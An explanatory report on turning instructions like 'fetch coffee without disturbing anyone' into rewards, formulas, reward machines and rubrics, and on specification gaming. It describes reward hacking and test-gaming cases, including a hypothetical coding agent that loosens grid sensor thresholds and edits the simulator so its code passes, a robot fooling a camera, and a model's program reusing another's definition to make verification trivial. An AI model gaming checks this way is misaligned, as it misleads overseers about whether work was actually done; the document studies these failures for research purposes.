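The pilot who always visits the fish before the shipwreck could settle whether the order matters by saying, for example, "Either order is fine." A short instruction like this can resolve an ambiguity that remains after twenty recordings, but it leaves other parts of the task unspecified.

Suppose Alice tells the robot, "Fetch coffee without disturbing anyone." The robot can take either of two routes, and both get the coffee delivered. The short route takes 5 steps and goes through a meeting room, with a 0.1 chance of disturbing someone. The long route takes 12 steps and disturbs no one.

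### One sentence, three tasks

Here are three ways to turn the sentence into a specification. In the formula, o stands for "the coffee arrives" and d for "the robot disturbs someone".

| Specification | Short route | Long route | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward of 1 for arrival, with γ = 0.9 | 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66 | 0.9¹¹ ≈ 0.31 | Takes the short route |
| Highest probability of F o ∧ G ¬d | 0.9 | 1 | Takes the long route |
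| Fewest expected steps, with at most 0.05 expected disturbances | 5 steps, 0.1 disturbances | 12 steps, 0 disturbances | Takes each route half the time |

In the last row, a robot that takes the short route with probability p causes 0.1p disturbances on average. The limit therefore allows p = 0.5, and the robot needs 8.5 steps on average.

Whether a translation of Alice's sentence preserves optimality is undefined until someone decides what she meant, because the sentence alone doesn't specify which behavior is optimal. If she meant the formula, the discounted reward is a bad translation, but if she only wanted reasonable care, the formula makes her wait for no good reason.

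The ambiguity is harmless when every reading leads to the same action. If the meeting room is empty today, the short route disturbs no one and is optimal under all three specifications. Alice therefore needs to settle only the differences that affect what the robot does in the offices where it will work, though the robot has to notice when it reaches a situation where those differences matter.

### Context, norms and the chance to ask

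Some of the meaning comes from context. "Anyone" probably doesn't include the receptionist, whose job is to answer questions, and the restriction matters more if a client is in the meeting room. Some also comes from norms that Alice would never think to mention, such as not taking the coffee from a colleague's desk. Alice can also clarify or change the instruction after the robot has set off.

The value of a clarifying question is easy to calculate if each reading is expressed as a penalty on the same scale. Suppose a disturbance is as bad as 200 extra steps under a strict reading and 20 under a relaxed one, and asking is as bad as q extra steps.

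| Choice | Cost if strict | Cost if relaxed | Average if both are equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short route | 25 | 7 | 16 |
| Long route | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Ask, then take the better route | 12 + q | 7 + q | 9.5 + q |

The robot should ask if a question is less of a burden than 2.5 extra steps. If it knows about the client and gives the strict reading a probability of 0.9, asking is worth at most half a step, so it should usually take the long route without asking. A question is also an interruption, which is a further reason not to ask here.

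If the robot cannot ask Alice which reading she meant, this kind of uncertainty reduces to an ordinary reward, because the average of two Markov rewards is another Markov reward. If it can ask, its state must include her answer, and if she can revise the instruction at any time, the state must include whatever she has said that still applies. Averaging fails if one reading is a formula and another is a limit on an expected total, because nothing determines how to weigh them against each other.

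### Writing the reward as code

A language model can write a reward function directly as a program. Parac and Ardon cite several methods that do this, including Eureka and Text2Reward. Standard algorithms can use the resulting reward, so any loss of the instruction's meaning happens when the model writes the program.

For Alice's errand, a natural program subtracts 1 for each step and λ for each disturbance. The total penalty is 5 + 0.1λ for the short route and 12 for the long one, so they tie at λ = 70. The robot goes through the meeting room if the model sets λ to 50, and goes round if it sets λ to 100. Both are plausible round numbers, and Alice's sentence gives no reason to prefer either. The program looks strict with either value, so she could easily approve it without realising which route it favours.

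Alice can test for this by having the model write several programs and comparing the policies they produce in a simulator. If the policies differ, she can clarify which behavior she wants.

### Translating language into temporal logic

A formula avoids the need for an exchange rate between steps and disturbances. Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, count a translation as correct if exactly the same runs satisfy it as satisfy the formula the user intended. For example, "Visit street 5 while ensuring you never enter parking lot 2" should become

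F street5 ∧ G ¬lot2.

Their test assumes that each instruction has one intended formula, and it does not let the translator ask the user for clarification.

Schön and colleagues designed a small translator that can run on a robot's own computer. It chooses answers to questions such as whether the instruction includes a place to avoid, and which place, rather than generating text. A fixed rule then assembles the formula, so the result is always grammatical. For sentences with nested conditions, the translator chooses one level of the formula at a time. They compared it with two large models that run in data centres. The table gives the percentage of wrong formulas.

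| Instructions | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Small translator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errands with numbered places and objects | 9.0% | 11.5% | 20.0% |
| Sentences with nested conditions | 26.0% | 26.7% | 33.7% |
| Commands for a mine rover | 2.8% | 3.8% | 4.6% |

Even at a 2.8% error rate, a rover that received 50 commands a day would get more than one wrong formula a day on average. The test commands may also be easier than real ones, because a language model paraphrased them and the formulas all came from a known list of patterns.

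The small translator's questions could produce the right formula in 674 of the 678 errand cases (99.4%). It was right 80% of the time overall, so nearly all its errors came from misreading the instruction rather than from being unable to express the right formula.

Documents written for human readers are a harder test. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) had six general-purpose models from 2025 translate each of 15 requirements from software documents five times. Depending on the model, 17% to 37% of the formulas were wrong. The most common errors included leaving out part of the requirement, defining a proposition badly and writing a formula that a forbidden run could satisfy.

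The length of a requirement was a poor guide to its difficulty. One of the hardest allowed a manual override except under two conditions, and 83% of the formulas for it were wrong. The typical mistake was to reverse an implication. Suppose Alice says, "You may use the lift except during a fire drill." A model might write

G(¬drill → permitted),

which requires the lift to be permitted when there is no drill but places no restriction on what happens during one. The formula she needs is

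G(drill → ¬permitted).

The wrong formula is grammatical and resembles the sentence, so someone who does not know temporal logic is unlikely to notice the error. Newcomb and Ochoa had the models explain each formula in ordinary language, and they recommend a tool that draws formulas as timelines.

They also point out that a requirement often has several correct formalisations, so they used their own formulas as guides and judged the models' answers by meaning. In Alice's errand, F o ∧ G ¬d forbids disturbances forever, while (¬d) U o forbids them only until the coffee arrives. A test for equivalence would count either formula as an error if the other was the reference. But if the run ends on delivery, both lead the robot to take the long route. An error rate based on equivalence can therefore overstate how much translation errors affect behaviour. It can also understate this if the reference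 formula is not what the speaker meant.

A correct formula can still be lost when someone turns it into a reward. Pannacci, Fanti and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization*, give a reward of 1 once a run is certain to satisfy the formula and −1 once it is certain to violate it, and then end the run. For (¬d) U o, suppose that any disturbance on the short route happens on the third move. With γ = 0.9, the two routes are worth

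- short: 0.9 × 0.9⁴ − 0.1 × 0.9² ≈ 0.51
- long: 0.9¹¹ ≈ 0.31

so the robot takes the short route again. With γ = 0.99, the values are about 0.77 and 0.90, and it takes the long one.

The robot also has to recognise the events in the formula. Pannacci and colleagues, like Umili and colleagues, used the rewards to learn what the symbols look like in images, but they trained one policy to follow many formulas, including new ones. That policy performed nearly as well as one given the true labels.

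### Translating language into reward machines

RM-VLM, the November 2026 method that uses a vision-language model to label camera images, starts from task descriptions in ordinary language. A language model reads all the descriptions and lists the propositions the tasks need. It then writes a reward machine for each task by splitting the task into parts and combining the machines for those parts.

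In 114 of 120 attempts, the language model wrote a machine equivalent to one written by an expert. The other six machines were malformed, which a program can detect before the robot moves. When the model received the experts' propositions, all 120 machines were right. The 5% error rate without those propositions is lower than most of the error rates for formulas, but the task descriptions were unusually explicit (such as going to a red triangle, then a green one, then a blue one) and contained no word as vague as "disturbing".

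The policies learned from the expert-written machines, so their success rates do not reflect errors in translating the sentence. The table compares RM-VLM with a method that uses the vision-language model to judge whether the whole task is complete.

| Task | Judging the whole task | RM-VLM | RM-VLM with true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid: visit six objects in an order set by colour | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
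| Robot arm: open a drawer and a window | 0.73 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Robot arm: close and lock both | 0.09 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| 3D room: pick up three balls in order, but never a box | 0.18 | 0.56 | 0.58 |

Wrong labels account for most of the failures in the third row. The model was right about whether the window was fully open in only 59% of images. The window was fully open in 36% of them, so always answering "no" would have been right 64% of the time. Someone also had to specify in the question that a partly open window does not count, another choice about meaning that the original instruction did not settle. In the last row, true labels hardly help, so the main difficulty is learning the task.

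### Judges and rubrics

A model can judge whether a run succeeded without a formula or machine. It can evaluate the run against the whole instruction, including vague words such as "disturbing", but it needs a record of what happened, as the first row of the table shows.

Parac and colleagues examined this problem with the task "reach a triangle, then a circle". Their method asks the model how much progress each image shows, and presents the images in random order because models tend to give later images higher scores whatever they contain. But a single image of the grid doesn't show whether the robot has already visited the triangle. On successful runs, the correlation between the scores and the true order of the images was 0.54. It rose to 0.88 when the researchers coloured visited objects yellow, and to 0.99 when they split each run at the triangle and scored the two parts separately.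 The yellow markers are a form of state augmentation, since they add a record of visited objects to each image.

A written rubric breaks the judgement into separate criteria. Newcomb and Ochoa used a checklist of this kind to evaluate formulas, listing the propositions, operators and logical relationships that each correct answer should contain. For the coffee errand, Alice might award 50 points for delivery, 45 for disturbing no one and 5 for finishing within ten steps. The expected scores are

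- short route: 50 + 0.9 × 45 + 5 = 95.5
- long route: 50 + 45 = 95.

The rubric gives 45 points for disturbing no one and 5 for speed, but the robot still takes the short route. That route disturbs someone one time in ten, so it loses 4.5 points on average, while the long route always loses the 5 points for speed. If Alice instead gives a score of 0 to any run in which the robot disturbs someone, the short route is worth 90 points on average and the long route is still worth 95. The original rubric also gives 45 points to a robot that never moves, because it disturbs no one.

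A judge's score reduces to a Markov reward if the state records everything the judge considers, as with any other score for whole runs of a task that ends. The reduction preserves the score, but the score may already differ from what Alice wanted.

### Agents that take instructions directly

An agent built on a language model can act on the instruction "Fetch coffee without disturbing anyone" even if no one has written a reward, formula or rubric for the errand. OpenAI's public Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave, including how they should handle such instructions. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published in October 2026, explains that models must understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation.

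OpenAI's revised Model Spec warns against two opposite mistakes, in a passage that the blogger thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. A model that follows instructions only literally fails in situations the user did not foresee, while one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" replaces the user's judgement with its own. OpenAI wants the model to treat instructions and context as evidence of what the user intends, and to leave the decision to the user when that evidence is not enough.

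Several of the Spec's examples show how this works:

- **Context.** A user asks for pad thai, and an old order confirmation mentions a severe peanut allergy. The model should point this out and ask whether to add a note to the order. It should not ignore the allergy or add the note without asking. Similarly, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), a model comparing job offers may use a preference for predictable hours that the user mentioned earlier, provided that it shows this assumption and lets the user correct it.
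- **Unstated norms.** In an example from Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, a user tells the model to get a $150 airline fee cancelled by any means, and the airline makes exceptions only for bereaved travellers. The model may not invent a death in the family. It should report that it failed and ask whether the user will pay.
- **Revision.** A user has asked the model to stop them ordering sweets on impulse, then asks for a chocolate cake. The model should check once and place the order if the user confirms. If the user wants cupcakes for their child's class, it should not ask at all.
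- **Explicit limits.** Before booking a business trip, the model should propose a budget and a deadline. It must then keep to them, even if exceeding them would serve the user's interests.

The last example turns a vague request into hard constraints that the user can inspect. The Spec also makes controlling side effects a default that users can explicitly override. If Alice had said only "Fetch coffee", the robot would still have had a reason to avoid the meeting room.

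OpenAI asks its models to follow a chain of command, in which instructions have different levels of authority, rather than to maximise a single quantity that combines all considerations. *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes benefiting humanity as the company's own goal, not one for the models to pursue on their own initiative. A strict order of priorities like the chain of command generally has no equivalent Markov reward.

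The examples do not settle every case. Thezvi objects that many of the new ones have obvious answers and so give little guidance on difficult conflicts. He would also like users to be able to bind themselves more firmly than in the cake example. The Spec describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, and OpenAI acknowledges that they do not yet fully behave this way, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

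### Rewards during training

Although no one writes a reward for the coffee errand, rewards helped shape how the agent interprets the instruction. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare responses, and a reward model learns to predict which ones they prefer. Training then adjusts the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores more highly.

The people making the comparisons need a standard to apply. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec*, which accompanied the first version in 2024, describes a plan to give the Spec as guidelines to the researchers and trainers who work on this process. Interconnects' *OpenAI’s Model (behavior) Spec, RLHF transparency, personalization questions* traces the idea to the labelling instructions for InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model. The Spec can therefore serve as a long rubric during training, even if no one consults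 it when Alice asks for coffee.

In a common version of this training, the policy π maximises the average of

r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)),

where x is the instruction, y is the response, r is the learned reward and π₀ is the model before this training. The second term penalises moving too far from π₀. The best policy is

π(y|x) proportional to π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β).

Suppose the original model asks about the meeting room half the time and otherwise sets off at once. If the reward for asking is 1 higher than the reward for setting off, and β = 0.5, the trained model is e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely to ask as to set off, so it asks 88% of the time.

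The instruction plays the same role here as the goal in goal-conditioned learning. But the penalty depends on the policy's own probabilities, as a bonus for randomness does, so the full training objective is not a Markov reward.

Whether the instruction has already been reduced to a reward depends on what "reduced" means. If it means that the reward explains how the agent came to behave as it does, the claim is largely right, although the agent's earlier training on text also helps it understand the words.

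As a description of the finished agent, the claim is true but says little. Rearranging the formula for the best policy gives

r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) + a constant for each x.

This assigns a reward to every response to every instruction, including instructions that never appeared in training. In the example, it recovers the difference of 1 between asking and setting off. But the same calculation works for any policy that gives some probability to every response π₀ could give, including a policy that misreads every instruction. Like the reward of 0 for an agent's own actions and −1 for all others, the resulting reward reflects what the agent tends to do, whether or not Alice wanted it.

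The agent's training rewards came from other instructions and other people's judgements, and the agent generalises from them to Alice's instruction. Her sentence has not itself been reduced to a reward, because training does not produce a reward for her errand and check that its optimal policies do what she meant. Measuring how well the agent generalises requires a set of new instructions and someone who can decide what each one meant.

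## Specification gaming with goals, constraints and formulas

An agent games a specification when its behaviour satisfies the specification as written or measured, but not what the author intended. The best-known cases involve rewards. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) cites a boat in a racing game that went round in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the track. Similarly, the robot in the coffee example moved back and forth for a hint of 0.2 and never delivered the coffee.

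A designer might hope to avoid this by not using rewards. But the usual argument for expecting specification gaming has three premises, and none of them mentions reward:

1. The specification as written differs from the author's intention in some situations.
2. The agent, or the process that trains it, judges success through a measurement, such as a camera image, a labelling function or a set of tests, and the measurement is sometimes wrong.
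3. A strong enough search for behaviour that scores well will find a situation where one of these differences helps.

The first premise holds for almost any office errand, but not for a chess problem, where checkmate is the only goal. The second also has exceptions, since a program that checks a mathematical proof line by line is very hard to fool. Gaming needs only one of the two premises to hold, so even a perfect proof checker can't prevent it if someone has written down the wrong theorem.

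The third premise depends on how the agent chooses among plans. Suppose every honest delivery plan passes the test with probability 0.95, while one plan in a thousand is a trick that passes with probability 0.99. An agent that picks at random among plans scoring at least 0.9 uses the trick one time in a thousand, while an agent that maximises the score always uses it. If the honest plans were certain to pass, no trick could score higher, so a maximiser would have no reason to prefer one. A discounted reward would still favour a faster trick. Goals and formulas can therefore weaken the third premise, but only where an honest plan can reach the top score.

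### When a better score means a worse result

Skalse and colleagues studied the argument for rewards. They call two reward functions hackable, for a given environment and set of policies, if some policies π and π′ satisfy

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′),

where J₁ and J₂ are the expected returns. If J₁ is the proxy that Alice wrote and J₂ is what she wants, moving from π to π′ improves the score and makes the result worse.

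Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each room it cleans adds a fixed reward.

| True rewards (attic, bedroom, kitchen) | Proxy rewards | Choice that the proxy gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | None |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Attic alone over bedroom and kitchen |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | None |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Attic and bedroom over kitchen alone |

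The two safe rows are safe only for deterministic policies. In the first row, a robot that always cleans only the kitchen has a proxy value of 0 and a true value of 1. A robot that cleans the attic half the time and otherwise does nothing has a value of 0.5 on both, so the proxy ranks the two robots in the wrong order.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this always happens. If the set contains all stationary policies, including random ones, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. The reason is easiest to see if the robot may also toss a coin at the start to choose between two policies. If we plot each policy as a point, with its proxy score on the horizontal axis and its true score on the vertical axis, tossing a coin between two policies gives a point on the line between theirs, so the points form a convex region.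 If the region has any area, it contains a point below and to the right of another, which is a reversal. Without a reversal, all the points lie on a line that does not slope downwards. If the line rises, the two rewards agree about every pair of policies.

Looking only at policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy does not help, because the right-hand edge of the region still has area. But if the robot is restricted to finitely many policies, and at least two of them have different occupancy measures, every reward has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to it.

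Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is strict. It counts a reversal even if no learning algorithm would ever encounter it. For instance, a robot learning to wash dishes is unlikely to solve climate change, so it hardly matters that its reward undervalues that outcome. They add that a hackable proxy is far from certain to be hacked. They cite earlier experiments in which researchers deliberately built imperfect proxies, and optimising these led to hacking in five of nine settings.

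*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proposes a less strict definition. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates it, a proxy is a reasonable target if it correlates with the true reward under some reference policy. Optimising such a proxy counts as hacking if the optimal policy for the proxy has a lower true return than the reference policy. A few misranked policies therefore don't matter as long as optimising the proxy leaves Alice better off than she was under the reference policy.

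### How far the theorem extends

The picture of the convex region applies whenever tossing a coin to choose between two policies averages their scores. This is true of rewards, and also of the probability of reaching a goal or satisfying a formula. Suppose the errand is to fetch coffee without disturbing anyone, but Alice writes only F o ("the coffee arrives"). The short route disturbs someone one time in ten, and the long route now includes a lift that fails one time in twenty.

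| Route | Probability of F o | Probability of what Alice wants |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 | 0.9 |
| Long | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The written formula ranks the routes in the wrong order. The same argument applies as for rewards. Suppose the probability of satisfying the written formula varies between policies, and so does the probability of satisfying the intended one. Then the two formulas rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, unless the two probabilities always rise and fall together.

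The argument does not cover thresholds, because averaging does not apply to a verdict of "acceptable" or "unacceptable". If Alice accepts every policy with at least a 0.93 probability of doing what she wants, and treats all acceptable policies alike, her rule never ranks a worse policy above a better one. But she has to apply the threshold to the right quantity. If she instead requires at least a 0.97 probability of F o, she accepts the short route and rejects the long one.

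Skalse and colleagues conclude that a reward for a narrow task will always be hackable with respect to a person's broader values. They list constrained reinforcement learning and imitation among the possible alternatives. Their theorem gives a reason to look for alternatives, but it doesn't show that these are safer.

### How much a designer would have to specify

Neither definition of hacking limits how bad the result can be. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes conditions under which the result is catastrophic. In the paper's model, a designer has a true reward for each outcome but gives the agent only a proxy. The agent then learns how the environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

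Marklund and colleagues compare the result with two baselines. V₀ is the best expected true reward from a policy chosen without any information about the environment or the designer's wishes. An untrained humanoid robot, for example, falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. V̄ is the best expected true reward from a capable agent that maximises a reward function chosen without that information. They expect V̄ to be much lower than V₀, because a very capable agent with an arbitrary goal would rearrange the world to suit that goal. They call a result catastrophic if its value is below a threshold V† between the two baselines.

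Their main theorem states that to avoid catastrophe, the proxy must contain at least

(1/p) × D(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2)

bits of information about the true reward. Here σ̄ is the standard deviation of the true reward in the second baseline, and D(a ‖ b) = a log₂(a/b) + (1 − a) log₂((1 − a)/(1 − b)) measures how far apart two probabilities are. For each outcome, consider the probability that a capable agent could bring it about if it tried, averaged over the environments it might be in. The highest such probability is p. If p is small, any particular safe outcome is probably out of reach, so the designer has to supply a long list of alternatives.

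With V† = 0.5, V̄ + σ̄/2 = 0.01 and p equal to one in a million, the bound is about 2.3 million bits, or 300 kilobytes, which is easily manageable. But Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing one safe outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes, and that the list might need millions or billions of outcomes. For D to reach even one terabyte, V̄ + σ̄/2 would have to be about 2 to the power of minus 16 trillion, so the argument requires safe outcomes to be almost unimaginably rare.

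The theorem also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so an agent that learns one flooded office is bad learns nothing about the next. A second theorem relaxes this assumption by letting the agent generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, but not at all between groups.

In a hypothetical example, a coding agent runs the software for an electricity grid, and its proxy counts power cuts and checks whether the code passes simulated safety tests. Most cuts happen because sensors trigger a protective shutdown, so the agent loosens the sensors' thresholds. It then edits the simulator so the code still passes. The designer could forbid both tricks after seeing them, but could not list every such trick beforehand.

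The model also covers goals and formulas about finite runs, since each amounts to a proxy that assigns 1 to outcomes that satisfy it and 0 to the rest. Many outcomes then tie, and the model breaks ties using a fixed list. The theorem would not cover a planner that chose the most ordinary of the tied plans. It also would not cover an agent that imitates a person's actions, because the model includes only objectives defined over outcomes.

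Marklund and colleagues also prove that a penalty can make an imperfect proxy useful by keeping the agent close enough to the uninformed policies. Under a mild condition, some proxy then does better than V₀, however little information the designer can convey. They also suggest updating the objective during deployment, since the theorem assumes that the designer fixes it in advance.

### Fooling the test for a goal

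Skalse and colleagues mention a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead placed itself between the object and the camera, so the learned reward wrongly counted this as a grasp. The goal of having the object in the gripper was correct, but the second premise was wrong because success was judged from a camera image.

Suppose Alice's robot reaches its goal when a scale on its tray reads at least 300 grams in the office. She later adds a thermometer. The table gives the probability that each plan succeeds and passes her tests.

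| Plan | Coffee arrives | Scale test | Scale and thermometer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch coffee | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Put a paperweight on the tray | 0 | 0.99 | 0 |
| Fetch hot water | 0 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The robot chooses the paperweight when the test uses only the scale, and hot water when it uses both instruments. Its choices are the same whether Alice writes the task as a reward of 1 for passing, a goal state or the formula F "full cup", because all three use the same test.

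A planner that uses an explicit model of the office may avoid this problem. If the model contains both the coffee and the scale's reading, and the goal refers to the coffee, then a paperweight does not achieve the goal and the robot gains nothing by using it. A reward on the same variables would work just as well. Skalse and colleagues similarly note that a reward function can in principle forbid tampering if the state captures the tampering's effects. Whether the task is specified by a goal or a reward, someone has to build a model that correctly distinguishes coffee from everything else that produces the same sensor readings.

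### Harm outside the cost function

A constraint limits only what its cost function counts. If Alice wants quick deliveries and limits the expected number of broken vases, but forgets about some reports that a colleague has spread out on the floor, the constraint doesn't protect the reports.

| Route | Moves | Expected broken vases | Trampled reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past the vases | 4 | 0.05 | No |
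| Over the reports | 5 | 0 | Yes |
| Round the outside | 12 | 0 | No |

Without a limit, the robot goes past the vases and leaves the reports alone. With a limit of 0.01, it goes past the vases 20% of the time and tramples the reports the other 80%. With a limit of 0, it always tramples the reports. Tightening the limit therefore shifts the harm from the vases to the reports, where it isn't measured.

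Even so, constraints can make one kind of mistake less likely. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2022), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to reach a goal in a simulated arena like those in video games. They wanted it to look at a marker 90% of the time, stay out of lava 99% of the time and avoid running out of energy 99% of the time. They first tried the usual method of subtracting a penalty for each lapse, testing seven penalty sizes for each requirement.

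| Requirements | Training runs | Agents that met the requirements and navigated well |
|---|---|---|
| Marker | 7 | Several |
| Marker and lava | 49 | 2 |
| Marker, lava and energy | 343 | 0 |

Each run lasted three million steps, so the last search used about a billion steps without finding a good agent.

Roy and colleagues instead use cost functions that equal 1 when the agent shows a certain behaviour and 0 otherwise. A designer can then state each limit as a share of the agent's time, without running experiments, and a Lagrangian method adjusts the weights during training. This also avoids a common side effect of per-step bonuses, which can encourage an agent to put off finishing, and of per-step penalties, which can encourage it to end the run early.

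These results support using constraints to avoid choosing the wrong weights, which is one way a specification can differ from the designer's intention. Constraints don't help with a harm the designer never thought of, and Roy and colleagues acknowledge that badly chosen cost functions can still lead to unforeseen behaviour. An agent that may spend 1% of its time in lava can also use that allowance for a regular shortcut, even if the designer meant it to cover accidents.

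### Requests that never come

Suppose every room has a call button, and Alice wants the robot to come whenever someone presses one. If b stands for "someone presses a button" and a for "the robot arrives", the formula is

G(b → F a).

If the robot tries to answer every call, it satisfies the formula with probability 0.98, because there is a 2% chance that the lift breaks down for good and leaves a call unanswered. If it instead unplugs all the buttons before anyone arrives in the morning, it satisfies the formula with probability 1, because nobody ever makes a call.

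People who verify hardware and software call this vacuous satisfaction. Kupferman and Vardi, in *Vacuity detection in temporal model checking*, use almost the same formula as their example, and credit Beer and colleagues with a method for detecting the problem. Gurfinkel and Chechik (2010), in *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic*, describe it as serious in practice, because users see that the formula holds and conclude that the system is correct. Beer and colleagues' idea was to check whether changing part of the formula makes any difference. For the call buttons, the check has three steps:

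1. Confirm that the system satisfies G(b → F a).
2. Replace F a with "false". The formula becomes G(b → false), which is the same as G ¬b, "nobody ever presses a button".
3. If the system satisfies this formula too, the robot's arrival made no difference, and the original formula holds vacuously.

If the changed formula fails, the run that violates it is useful evidence because it shows someone pressing a button and the robot coming. A program can do this check without knowing what Alice intended, which is an advantage of formulas over a reward written only as a table of numbers.

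However, a robot can easily pass the check by answering one call and then unplugging the buttons, which satisfies the original formula but not G ¬b. Alice could add G F b, which requires the calls to continue, but then the robot could press a button itself whenever it was standing next to one.

The check can also give false warnings. "Every fire sets off the alarm" holds vacuously in a simulator without fires, so the check flags it even though nothing is wrong with the alarm. Ben-David and Kupferman observe in *A Framework for Ranking Vacuity Results* that users find some of these warnings highly informative and others meaningless, so someone still has to decide which ones matter.

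### Breaking the assumption

A robot cannot guarantee that it will deliver coffee if people might block the corridor forever. Designers therefore often write specifications of the form A → G, where A describes what the environment will do and G describes what the system must guarantee. A program can then construct a controller that satisfies the formula whatever the environment does. But A → G is also true whenever A is false, so the controller can satisfy it by preventing the environment from behaving as A describes.

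*Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) gives an example with two robots in a maze that has two rows of three cells. Walls separate the rows except in the middle column. The controlled robot must keep visiting the upper left and lower right corners. The assumption is that the other robot keeps visiting the lower left and upper right corners, so it will always get out of the way eventually.

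A standard tool produced a controller that makes its robot wait until the other robot moves to the upper row, then drive to the lower left corner and stay there. The other robot can no longer reach that corner, so the assumption is false and the formula is true, although the controlled robot never does its own job. If the other robot is slow to move at the start, the controlled robot parks in the middle passage instead. Majumdar and colleagues report that such tools regularly produce controllers like this.

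One earlier remedy made a controller lose if it broke a safety guarantee before the environment broke a safety assumption. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (2014) shows why this is not enough. If the guarantee is that every request eventually gets a grant, a controller can force the environment to break its assumption by never giving grants. No finite delay breaks that guarantee, so the controller never breaks it first.

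Majumdar and colleagues add a second requirement, called non-conflictingness. After any finite beginning of a run that the controller allows, the environment must still have some way to meet its recurring goals. Under this requirement, their algorithm finds the sensible strategy for the maze, in which the robot waits for the other robot to pass, crosses, and later does the same on the way back. The algorithm's worst-case running time grows with the square of the number of states, as it does for the standard method.

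An omega-regular objective cannot include this requirement, because it accepts or rejects each run on its own, and whether a run meets this requirement depends on what else could have happened under the same controller. A reward machine also scores runs one at a time, so it can't express the requirement either. The same is true of Skalse and Abate's instruction that the robot should always be able to return to the start.

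The repair protects only the assumption that Alice wrote down, and it ensures only that this assumption can still be met. A robot that blocked the passage for a year before each crossing would still satisfy both requirements.

### Programs and proofs that pass the checker

AI-written programs and proofs provide evidence on a larger scale. A verifier checks a program against a formal specification for every possible input, so there is almost no measurement error, and the remaining problems come mostly from differences between the specification and what was intended.

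Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, examined programs in Dafny, a language whose verifier tries to prove that each program meets its stated postconditions, the conditions its output must satisfy. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to reproduce an earlier method on a set of simple programming tasks. The verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of those had no postcondition, and only 1.9% had one that referred to a definition in a separate specification.

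A subtler failure can occur with a program that should return the largest number in a list. Its postcondition uses a definition named "MaxCorrect", but the definition only requires the answer to be at least 0, so a program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 passes.

The 1.9% figure alone is not evidence of gaming, because the model was following the method's own examples, which had no postconditions, and a program without the reference may still be correct. Vempaty and colleagues' method requires the reference, but on two other sets of tasks, 11.5% and 14.8% of its verified programs failed hidden tests. If the tests and tools are right, those programs met their specifications but not the requirements the specifications were meant to express.

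*When Verification Is Not Agreement* (2026) describes a clearer shortcut. One language model wrote a formal definition of who could join a clinical trial, and a second was supposed to work out the conditions independently so that the verifier could compare the two. In one case, the second model's program called the first model's definition, so the verifier compared the definition with itself and the proof was trivial. A separate check for such shortcuts caught this one and found no others among the cases of apparent agreement.

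In *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025), models received specifications and had to write both the programs and the proofs. The researchers blocked obvious tricks, such as replacing a postcondition with "true" or switching off the proof checker. They then inspected a sample of the successes by hand. About 9% of the specifications were too weak, and another 15% were poor translations from another language. When a specification was weak, the models sometimes gave a trivial solution, which the researchers count as correct because it solves the task as written.

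Having a model write the specification as well can make the problem worse. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) examined cases where models wrote specifications for faulty programs and the verifier accepted the faults. Usually, the specification contained the program's error rather than merely being too weak. Some of these failures can be detected automatically. For instance, *VerusEval* (2026) introduces a test that finds vacuous specifications without a correct one for comparison. But a specification that matches the wrong behaviour exactly is not vacuous, so finding the error requires other evidence of what the program was meant to do.

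In mathematics, too, a formal statement can fail to match the intended problem. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) found that some formal statements in a widely used problem set were much easier than the original problems, and that AI systems got full credit for proving them. According to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026), the published wording of that problem, by the mathematician Paul Erdős, was vague and his intention was unclear when Kevin Barreto announced in January 2026 that the AI system Aristotle had a proof. Aristotle has since fully resolved the problem, but a proof checker could not have determined which version Erdős meant.

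An error in a formal statement does not always affect the result. The formal version of another Erdős problem, number 124, included an unintended extra assumption, but Aristotle's proof did not use it. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) reports this case. It describes a collection of 7,559 formal statements, in which contributors have corrected 291 that did not match the intended mathematics.

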